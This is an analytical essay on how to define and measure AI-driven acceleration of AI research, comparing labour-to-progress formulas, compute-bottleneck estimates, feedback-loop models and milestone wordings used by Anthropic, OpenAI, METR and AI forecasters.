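Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the researchers would bring 1.23x the progress, and with an exponent of 0.7 it would bring 1.62x. Experienced managers might be able to tell which figure is closer.

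Greenblatt's older numbers, which still circulate, come from a different method. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he assumed that the shortage of compute removes a percentage of the speed that faster labour adds. Labour at 3x adds 2 to the original speed of 1. A 25% reduction leaves 1.5 of that 2, so software progress runs 2.5x as fast, and with a software share of two fifths, overall progress runs 1.6x as fast. For 10x labour he gave 3.2x overall, which implies a reduction of nearly 40%. The reduction is larger because he expected compute to limit progress more with each further doubling. He also mentioned the square root of the labour multiplier as a reasonable starting guess for software progress, which would have given overall speed-ups of only 1.3x for 3x labour and 1.9x for 10x.

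His 2026 constants convert 3x research labour into 1.55x AI progress, and 10x labour into 2.7x. The old and new results for 3x labour nearly agree, but only because two changes cancel out. He now expects that much labour to give 1.8x software progress, down from 2.5x, and he gives software a larger share of overall AI progress. Combining the 2024 share with the 2026 exponent would give about 1.3x, a figure he has never claimed.

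### Eight times, or forty

As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x serial labour acceleration to double the overall pace of AI progress. He describes his own formula as basically a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides AI research into coding and "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a project implement experiments sooner, and better taste lets it get more out of each one. Because compute for experiments is limited, further improvements in coding matter less and less, and taste increasingly determines the pace of progress. The forecasters run many simulations with different parameter values, most of which they describe as intuitive guesses.

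The gap between 5.3x and 8x is small given how uncertain the inputs are. With software at two thirds of progress, lowering Greenblatt's labour exponent from 0.55 to 0.44 would produce 8x. Keeping his weights and using a CES function with $\rho$ at about −0.4 would also produce 8x.

Anthropic's figure is much further away. Its system card for Mythos Preview states that doubling overall progress "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4x, so this seems to mean about 40x. With Greenblatt's constants, 40x labour would make software progress 7.6x faster and overall progress more than 5x faster. For 40x to produce only a doubling, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, below the lowest value he finds plausible. The CES version would need a $\rho$ of about −0.8, and software progress could then never exceed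 2.7x the old pace. Either way, Anthropic would have to believe that a shortage of compute already severely limits its research.

The sentence is easier to defend if "uplift" means something other than serial labour acceleration, such as current work acceleration. An answer of 40x might then correspond to a much smaller serial acceleration. Greenblatt allows for this reading, but thinks Anthropic should then say that the survey isn't clearly connected to any defined kind of uplift. If Anthropic has its own model of how labour converts into progress, that model differs a lot from the public ones and gives less cause for concern, and the company seems to be using it to make decisions. He wants Anthropic to publish it, even informally, or let an outsider review it privately. The request is reasonable, since Anthropic's conclusion about a safety threshold depends on a conversion that nobody outside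 the company can check.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Much of the argument about $\rho$ comes from the debate over whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Forethought, sets out Epoch AI's sceptical case, which draws on a study of American manufacturing that implies a $\rho$ of −0.4 between labour and capital. If AI research were similar, and labour and compute had equal weights, software progress could never exceed about 6x today's pace. The note gives a range of economic estimates for $\rho$ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds from about 2x to about 100x.

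Research fields may be more tightly constrained than factories. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields with a median of about −1, the value in Amdahl's law. His model predicts a larger speed-up than the law does, because a research team can move money between tasks. Suppose machines do the tasks that take a third of the budget and then become infinitely good at them. By Amdahl's law, progress would run 1.5x as fast. In Jones's model, the team also spends the freed third on the remaining tasks, and progress runs 2.25x as fast. An AI company short of chips could get this extra gain only if it could buy more chips.

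Jones finds that the share of human tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. With infinitely capable AI and $\rho$ at −1, automating a quarter of human research tasks speeds up progress by at most 4x, while automating 90% allows up to 225x. He names software design as a field where nearly all the work is cognitive and the gains could be enormous. AI research only partly fits that description because its ideas need expensive tests.

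Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than the economic estimates suggest. Those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour extrapolates far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI could supply smarter and faster ones too. In one survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be 6x faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best rather than its median employee. Over longer periods, firms also reorganise production around inputs that have become abundant, and estimates of $\rho$ rise towards zero. AI labs could similarly shift to research that needs little compute, such as scaffolding.

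Another objection is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. But the number of those the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, and algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against an absolute limit, though it doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with more chips.

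The note is weaker where it calls a maximum speed below 10x implausible. That claim rests on conversations with researchers, who said they could use unlimited labour to design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that researchers, when asked about a future with abundant AI labour, guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed their uncertainty. The lower end of that range is close to what Amdahl's law would predict.

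Forethought settles on a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck could stop an explosion in its late stages but would hardly affect a 2x milestone. That milestone would need between 5.3x and 6.1x labour with Greenblatt's weights. Lower values of $\rho$ are still possible. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour and compute substitute for each other from changes in their relative prices at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

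### Speed-ups that fade

All of these conversions give the speed-up at one moment. Greenblatt says explicitly that he sets aside diminishing returns, but over months or years ideas get harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard economic formula for this, which with total research effort $R$ in place of experiment compute becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

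where $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, which is proportional to $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. When $\beta$ is positive, better algorithms make the next percentage gain harder, so growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

A speed-up can fade quickly. Suppose research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal 1. If AI makes labour 4x as productive overnight, research effort jumps to 2.15x what it would have been and stays at that multiple. Software progress is immediately 2.15x as fast. Over the first full year, efficiency rises 5.3x instead of 3x, a speed-up of only 1.5x on a logarithmic scale. In the second year, the speed-up is 1.1x. Eventually the company returns to its old pace, about eight months ahead of where it would have been.

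To keep software progress at 2.15 times the old pace, the company would need research effort to grow more than tenfold every year instead of threefold. Hiring and chip purchases are unlikely to provide that growth on their own. The extra effort would have to come from AI that keeps improving, so the lasting speed-up depends on how much each better model helps build the next.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

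Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional gain in research effort from a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which nobody has measured properly;
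- the points gained on that index for each unit of logarithmic growth in efficiency, about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The unmeasured number, which is the increase in research effort from a one-point improvement in the model, must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At 15%, a one-point improvement raises research effort by 15%, which raises efficiency by about 15%, which adds roughly another point.

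For comparison, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI help went from nothing to the 4x in Anthropic's survey over that span, each point added about 9%. They think the 4x is very likely an overestimate and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

The 9% is also generous because it treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in all research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent, 4x labour raises research effort 2.15x, or about 5% per point. His own guess of 1.55x labour gives 1.5% per point. But the threshold depends on how fast software improves. Replacing 3x a year with Epoch AI's best guess of 10x lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the original 9% would exceed. Most, but not all, combinations of these numbers still lead to the conclusion "not yet".

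An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the contribution per point to be growing, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons on research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Both companies reported these figures themselves, but the figures concern coding and research taste, which the AI Futures model treats as the drivers of automation.

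In that model, improvements in AI's research taste could sustain a feedback loop without better coding or more compute. Each doubling of capability could come faster than the last, provided that AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Once AI has made human researchers obsolete, takeoff lasts months in some simulations and stalls until more chips arrive in others. Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks there is a 30% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year.

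Compute could also weaken the loop at the training stage if new algorithms, like the transformer, help mainly in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and might find other kinds if chips were scarce. Training time is another obstacle because a new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, reply that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs as well as experiments.

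AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI improves only one of them. Progress jumps at first, then stalls as the other process comes to account for nearly all of the compute. Some gains are also limited, since code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. Such a spurt could take a company past a threshold for software progress, even if the company returns to its old pace a year later.

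## Choosing between concrete and abstract definitions

Once the drafter of a milestone has decided which speed-up to count, the wording determines how people can tell whether it has happened. A concrete definition specifies an observable event, such as an AI system passing a certain test or taking over a certain job. An abstract definition sets a threshold for the quantity that matters, such as overall progress running at twice its old rate, and someone has to estimate whether it has been reached.

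People can usually agree on whether a concrete, clearly defined event has happened. But the event may bring no speed-up if the AI has taken over work that wasn't holding research back. A speed-up can also come without the event. Epoch AI found that on three of four capability measures, a separate trend for reasoning models fitted the data best, with progress roughly two to three times as fast as for other models. This acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with models doing more computation before they answer. Researchers could make both changes without automating their own jobs, so the acceleration could have happened even if no milestone for automated research had been reached.

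An abstract definition avoids both errors because the speed-up itself is the milestone. But nobody can observe effective compute directly. Epoch AI's 80% range for yearly software progress, from 2x to 50x, is so wide that two competent analysts could disagree for years about whether the pace had doubled. Five concrete milestones that companies and forecasters have used show how much certainty a drafter gains by giving up the abstract target.

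### Anthropic's checkpoint and its entry-level researcher

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two concrete milestones below its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. The lower one, a "checkpoint", was the ability to autonomously perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert 2–8 hours. An evaluator can test this by timing experts on a set of tasks and giving the model the same tasks. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be, how often the model must succeed or how much it may cost to run. It also leaves out the parts of research that don't come as tasks, such as deciding what to try next.

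Anthropic used the checkpoint mainly to rule out that a model had reached either of the two higher thresholds, since a model that couldn't do a few hours of software work on its own could hardly automate a researcher. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would publish an update, start testing for the higher thresholds and aim to have stronger security nearly in place. This was a weaker response than in the first version of the policy, from 2023, where a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint in October 2024 because it had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require those safeguards.

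A test used to rule out a capability stops being useful once models pass it. LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread about an Anthropic system card that described all the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, with models near the top of the scale. The thread's writer thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. A 2–8 hour task still meant the same thing, but good results on such tasks could no longer show whether a model was below the higher thresholds.

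The next milestone up was AI that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. This sounds concrete because the job is easy to picture, but it is hard to observe whether AI has reached the milestone. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) discusses the same difficulty for office work. Managers who once dictated letters to secretaries now write their own emails, which takes much less labour but still some, so one might say that 95% of the work has been automated. The document also counts work as automated when the machine offers a close substitute, even if it isn't an exact one. It warns that a question worded this way might need "a small research project" to resolve.

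The job also changes while people wait for AI to take it over. If junior researchers now spend much of the day directing coding agents, an AI could do everything they did in 2024 and still be unable to do what they do today. A drafter can keep the milestone fixed by listing the job's tasks as of a stated date, but over time fewer people will have the job described in the list.

Even if a company had clearly reached the milestone, we would know little about how much its progress had sped up. Suppose it reached it by replacing 100 junior researchers with AI that does the same work at the same pace. The company would save on salaries, but its models would improve no faster. If it could instead afford to run 10,000 copies of the AI, progress might speed up a lot, depending on how many experiments its chips allowed and how quickly senior staff could read the results.

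### The share of code written by AI

A company can calculate the AI-written share of its code from its own records, once it decides how to count lines that an AI drafted and a person changed. This is probably the easiest of the five milestones to track. The main objection, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is that code volume is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

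The share of code that AI writes also can't rise above 100%. A move from 98% to 99% halves the share that people write, but the way the company works might change greatly or not at all. The figure's meaning changes as models improve, because a line that an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool counts the same as a line in a system that an agent designed, wrote and debugged overnight.

Agents also do a growing amount of work that a count of code doesn't include. When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August that category had grown, but technical help and monitoring of training runs had also increased notably. A company where the share of code written by agents had stopped rising at 95% could still be handing over more of its research to them every month.

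### Replacing the human coders

Forecasters have tried to define the automation of coding precisely enough to predict when it will happen. In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder is an AI system that codes 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that all the agents can run on 5% of the company's compute budget, and it does not count choosing or prioritising experiments as coding. For a company with 100 engineers, this means 3,000 agents with the combined output of 90,000 of its best engineers.

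The Automated Coder, which replaced it in the later forecasts, has a much lower bar. A footnote to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* specifies that the AI coders working alone must be as productive as the project's human coders would be without any AI. They too may use 5% of the project's compute. So the company with 100 engineers needs AI that can match those 100. In practice, AI would be speeding up coding by far more than this suggests, which is why Kokotajlo expects a coding uplift of about 20x at that point. AI that can do the hardest parts of the job well enough to replace people will presumably do the easier parts many times faster than they could.

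AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because the definition changed, that date isn't directly comparable with older forecasts for the superhuman coder, which is a different event.

The update also describes the Automated Coder more plainly as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company faces that choice, so testing for this milestone means asking managers what they would do, or running a trial that compares engineers working without AI to AI working without people. How well engineers would do without AI gets harder to judge every year, because they lose practice at working without it and inherit AI-written code that they may not know well.

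Forecasters disagree about which time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, could serve as an observable substitute. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median estimate was 10 years on tasks like those METR uses, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was still asking whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

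Coding uplift, which the forecasters now prefer, is harder to measure. Respondents to a METR survey on AI use estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It meant an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

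The goal had been public for almost a year, but its wording varied. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of a few days. The task length was the same in September, but an intern that works autonomously is a more demanding goal than one that works under human direction. Without a written definition from the start, nobody can tell whether OpenAI made the goal easier or had always meant the easier version.

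The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a number of tasks or a limit on help. A system that finishes one such task in ten under constant supervision could qualify, and so could one that finishes nine in ten after a single instruction. OpenAI's data give some idea of where its agents fall between these two. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI notes that the need for steering rises with complexity.

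OpenAI also published figures on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It would amount to quadrupling the research staff only if an agent's day were equal to a researcher's. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had far more compute by then. High-level planning remained rare among the agents' tasks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also reported.

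OpenAI did not give a speed-up factor for any of this. It wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace would probably increase less than the individual measures because research has many bottlenecks. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes how experts disagree about this kind of usage data. Some see AI use inside the companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The intern milestone doesn't help settle this disagreement, because both groups can accept that OpenAI reached it.

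### Six years of progress in two

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the opposite approach in a pilot published in August 2025. They set an abstract target and asked how likely it would become if various concrete events happened first. The participants were eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in general forecasting tournaments.

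METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration. At Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year, six years of growth comes to $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion. The same growth in two years would require $35^3$, or about 43,000x, each year. Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace is about 1,000x in a year.

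METR used a counterfactual to define the growth in effective compute between two models. Suppose a team had only the algorithms available when developers built the earlier model, and about three months to adapt them to more compute. The growth is the factor by which the team would have to increase compute to match the later model.

Three months is a sensible compromise. Old methods often break at a new scale for small reasons, such as badly chosen settings, so a team with no time to fix them would make the old algorithms look worse than they were. Given several years, the team would invent the newer algorithms itself, and the measured gain would disappear. No one could run the experiment to cover the full six years, because it would mean training a model with the methods of early 2018 and perhaps a billion times the compute of that period. The old methods also might not reach the later model's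 level at any scale.

The definition also needs a way to tell when two models perform equally well. Earlier research mostly used how accurately a model predicts text, but this measure misses the gains from post-training and reasoning. METR instead imagined, but did not convene, a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to compare the two models' economic value.

The median expert put the chance of threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and post-training was the part of AI progress most likely to accelerate. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress would have to be more than four times as fast as before to reach threefold acceleration overall. Both groups then gave new probabilities, assuming certain events had happened.

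| Condition | How someone would establish it | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human scores on RE-Bench | Run the test | Little change | Little change |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | Run the projects and judge the results | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Ask the panel | Over 50% | Divided, some much more sceptical |

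The participants also forecast four extreme events, among them a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts, but the two groups still disagreed.

### Why an easy test carries little information

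RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which METR has timed and scored human experts for up to eight hours. It is the most concrete condition in the pilot, and it hardly moved either group. Many participants already expected AI to reach the human level by 2027, and this alone limits how much the news could change their minds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a speed-up $S$ after an event $E$ is

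$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(S)}{P(E)}$$

A forecaster who gives 20% to the speed-up and 90% to the event can therefore go no higher than 22% when the event happens, even if a speed-up would be impossible without it. To go from 8% to 18%, as the median superforecaster did for month-long projects, a forecaster must have thought the event less likely than 44%. (The bound applies to each person, and only loosely to the median of a group.)

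The forecast can change much more if the expected event doesn't happen. Suppose the same forecaster would go from 20% to 21% on hearing that AI had beaten the human scores. To be consistent, they must drop to 11% on hearing that it had not. So an easy concrete test can help rule out a speed-up, as Anthropic's checkpoint did, even if passing it is almost no evidence of one.

RE-Bench's content is another reason for the small response. Its tasks have automatic scoring, need little background and don't involve large codebases. One participant doubted that it captures novelty or open-ended planning, and another expected some training to the test, even if unintended. Lifland and Jurkovic had listed what an AI with top scores on RE-Bench would still have to handle to be a superhuman coder, including longer projects, bigger codebases, vague instructions without automatic feedback, several projects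 at once and the particular systems of a frontier company, all at much lower cost. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps, with an allowance for unknown ones, add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Both forecasters guessed that when AI first reached the top of the benchmark, algorithmic progress would be only 5–60% faster than in 2024. They assumed that algorithms account for half of overall progress, so this means an overall speed-up of between 1.03x and 1.3x.

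Month-long projects are much closer to real research. METR concludes that seeing how AI does on them would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap between the medians shrank from 12 points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts may have already expected AI to manage such projects, or they may have thought that doing so wouldn't be enough for threefold acceleration. Even if AI completed the projects, both groups put the chance of threefold acceleration at only about one in five. If they are right, a milestone that treated success on month-long projects as proof of such an acceleration would usually be wrong.

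The deadline may be part of the reason. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027, so a speed-up that began a year after the projects would come too late to count. The same event might be a better sign of a smaller or slower acceleration, which the pilot did not cover.

The panel's verdict was the condition that changed the experts' views most, but it is also the least concrete. The verdict is informative because a panel would presumably weigh everything that a test leaves out, including whether AI can choose good research questions. This also means that the panelists would have the same disputes that a concrete milestone was supposed to avoid.

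These results support only modest conclusions. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind can shift it by more than the half-point rise in the table. METR calls some of the combined figures fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and it warns that the experts were not a representative sample. The participants also seem to have interpreted the target differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR's introduction may have added to the confusion by describing the event as the progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 happening every year, which is a different baseline from the one in the question. People who picture different futures can interpret an abstract target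 differently even when it is stated in numbers.

### Combining the two

One compromise is to keep the abstract target and attach concrete proxies to it. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this by giving each AI 2027 milestone a progress multiplier, such as 5 for the superhuman coder. An observer could check whether a milestone has been reached, but its multiplier is a guess and can be wrong even if the milestone is reached exactly as described. It is safer to use a proxy as a reason to investigate than to use it alone to decide whether the target has been reached. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a written argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

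An either/or clause lets a drafter combine a measurable condition with one that is easier to observe. The Anthropic policy required a full new assessment when either a model showed an improvement worth at least 4x in effective compute on automated tests, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no good measure of how much those improvements added. If effective compute grows 35x a year, a 4x increase takes a little under five months, so the first condition would normally apply first. The second would set a maximum interval if measured progress were slower.

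A speed-up milestone can't use the calendar in the same way, because if six months always counted as the same amount of progress, no acceleration could appear. Its second clause has to be an event, such as AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects. Each added clause makes a real speed-up less likely to go undetected, but it also makes the milestone more likely to be met without one, so the alternatives need to be about equally strong evidence of a speed-up. If one clause only required AI to beat human scores on RE-Bench, it would probably be met first and make the others irrelevant.

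A panel can judge an abstract target directly, but its questions need as much care as the choice of its members. The Forecasting Research Institute had difficulty with this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that has since also covered the effects of AI on AI research. In one question, participants predicted how a future panel would judge AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported their answers as if they were probabilities of the outcomes themselves, then corrected the wording after critics objected. The two can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that exactly a quarter of the panel will call progress "rapid" should answer 25%, even though they see no chance that a majority will.

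In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) criticised the same question for making people choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios with no option for "none of these". A panellist who thinks no scenario fits has to pick the nearest, and the vote count does not show this doubt. For a speed-up milestone, it would be better to ask each member to estimate the speed-up factor, with a range, and to fix in advance how many of them must put it above the threshold. The panel would also need access to a company's internal data. A panel judging OpenAI's intern from the published post would have known how often researchers stepped in during 4–8 hour tasks, but not how much faster OpenAI's models were improving as a result.

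## Setting the baseline, the threshold and the time window

A panel deciding whether AI progress is "twice as fast" needs a baseline, a threshold and a time window. The baseline is the rate to compare with. The threshold needs a definite scale, because doubling a growth factor is different from doubling a speed. The time window is the period over which the panel measures the new rate. Two analysts who agree on every data point can reach opposite verdicts if they choose these settings differently.

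### Which rate to compare with

The usual baselines are the average over a fixed historical period, the recent trend, and the rate that human researchers would achieve today without AI. Suppose frontier models now gain 30 points a year on a capability index. With invented but reasonable figures for the three baselines, the verdicts are:

| Baseline | Points a year | Speed-up | Twice as fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
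| Average for 2018–2024 | 10 | 3x | Yes |
| Trend of the past two years | 20 | 1.5x | No |
| Humans alone, today | 14 | 2.1x | Yes |

A fixed baseline period gives a stable target because its dates and rate of progress don't change once the drafter has written them down. That rate may be hard to establish, though, because few benchmarks can score both a 2018 model and a current one.

The recent trend is easier to measure, but a baseline that rolls forward hides cumulative acceleration. If progress gets 30% faster every year, a comparison with the year before always gives 1.3x and never reaches a threshold of 2x, even though the pace more than doubles in three years. A drafter who wants a recent baseline should therefore fix it at a stated date.

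Using the human-only rate as the baseline isolates what AI contributes, as the progress multiplier in AI 2027 does. Nobody can observe that rate, so an analyst has to estimate it with disputed formulas for converting labour and compute into progress. The rate also changes over time, falling as the easier ideas run out and rising as companies hire people and buy chips.

### Twice as fast on different scales

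A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives a worked example of doubling the speed of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a baseline year, effective compute grows 9x. Two such years make 81x, so progress at double speed means 81x in one year. A year of 18x would be only 1.3x as fast as the baseline.

In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor $F$ a year, progress that is $G$ times as fast multiplies it by $F^G$. Someone who doubles the factor by mistake gets a speed-up of only

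$$1 + \frac{\log 2}{\log F}$$

which is 1.6x when $F$ is 3 and 1.2x when $F$ is 35. The faster the baseline, the more the mistake weakens the milestone.

A twofold speed-up is calculated differently for other measures. A capability index that rises 15 points a year would have to rise 30. A time horizon that doubles every six months would have to double every three. These measures may not speed up together, so a milestone should name the one that determines whether it has been met.

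The threshold also needs a rule for uncertain estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9x as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5–2.8x. If the best estimate decides, a threshold of 2x has been narrowly missed. If the whole interval must lie above 2x, it has been missed by a wider margin. If the company has to act unless it can rule out a doubling, the threshold has been met, because the interval includes 2x.

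Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Since version 3.0, the threshold for automated research has applied once Anthropic determines that the conditions are met, which leaves doubtful cases to the company's judgement.

### How long the faster pace has to last

Suppose a company releases a model every three months and each one scores 4 points higher than the last, or 16 points a year. Then one release gains 10 points. The apparent speed-up depends on how far back the analyst looks:

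| Window ending with the strong release | Points gained | Yearly rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 40 | 2.5x |
| 6 months | 14 | 28 | 1.75x |
| 12 months | 22 | 22 | 1.4x |
| 24 months | 38 | 19 | 1.2x |

If later releases go back to gaining 4 points, the company will be about four and a half months ahead of its old trend but progressing no faster than before. It would have met the threshold for a doubling only with the shortest window.

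A long window, by contrast, is slow to register a real speed-up. If the pace doubles and stays there, the 12-month window shows 1.5x after six months and reaches 2x only after a full year. The 24-month window takes two years to reach 2x, and by then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in four years at the old pace. A drafter could use a six-month window for an early alert and a 12-month window for confirmation, and require several consecutive models above the old trend so that one outlier can't trigger the milestone.

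In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks scores for newer internal models rule out that explanation, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. A few more models can therefore change both an estimate and its interpretation, and outsiders don't normally see the unreleased ones.

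### How Anthropic's wording changed

Version 2.2, from May 2025, set the baseline at the 2018–2024 average, the threshold at twice that rate (about 1,000x a year in effective compute) and the window at one year. The measure applied to the world's most capable model, whichever company built it, so a company could not reach the threshold just by catching up with its rivals.

This version was less clear about causes. It called the threshold the ability to "cause dramatic acceleration", but its test required only that Anthropic observe or project enough growth, which could have come from investors paying for much larger training runs. Anthropic also had to estimate effective compute, and even careful analysts disagree widely about it.

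Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the numerical estimate. The threshold now applied once Anthropic judged a model able to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The speed-up had to come from the model, so bigger budgets alone no longer counted. Anthropic later acknowledged on its website that the new wording could mean either doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity.

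The two readings differ greatly. Anthropic had already passed a threshold of doubled productivity, judging by the gains its staff reported. Using Greenblatt's constants, doubled productivity makes overall progress only about 1.3x as fast.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, settled this in favour of aggregate capabilities. The footnote that gives the 9x and 81x figures also says that doubling researchers' productivity is a different idea. Under an alternative that Anthropic added, models also meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

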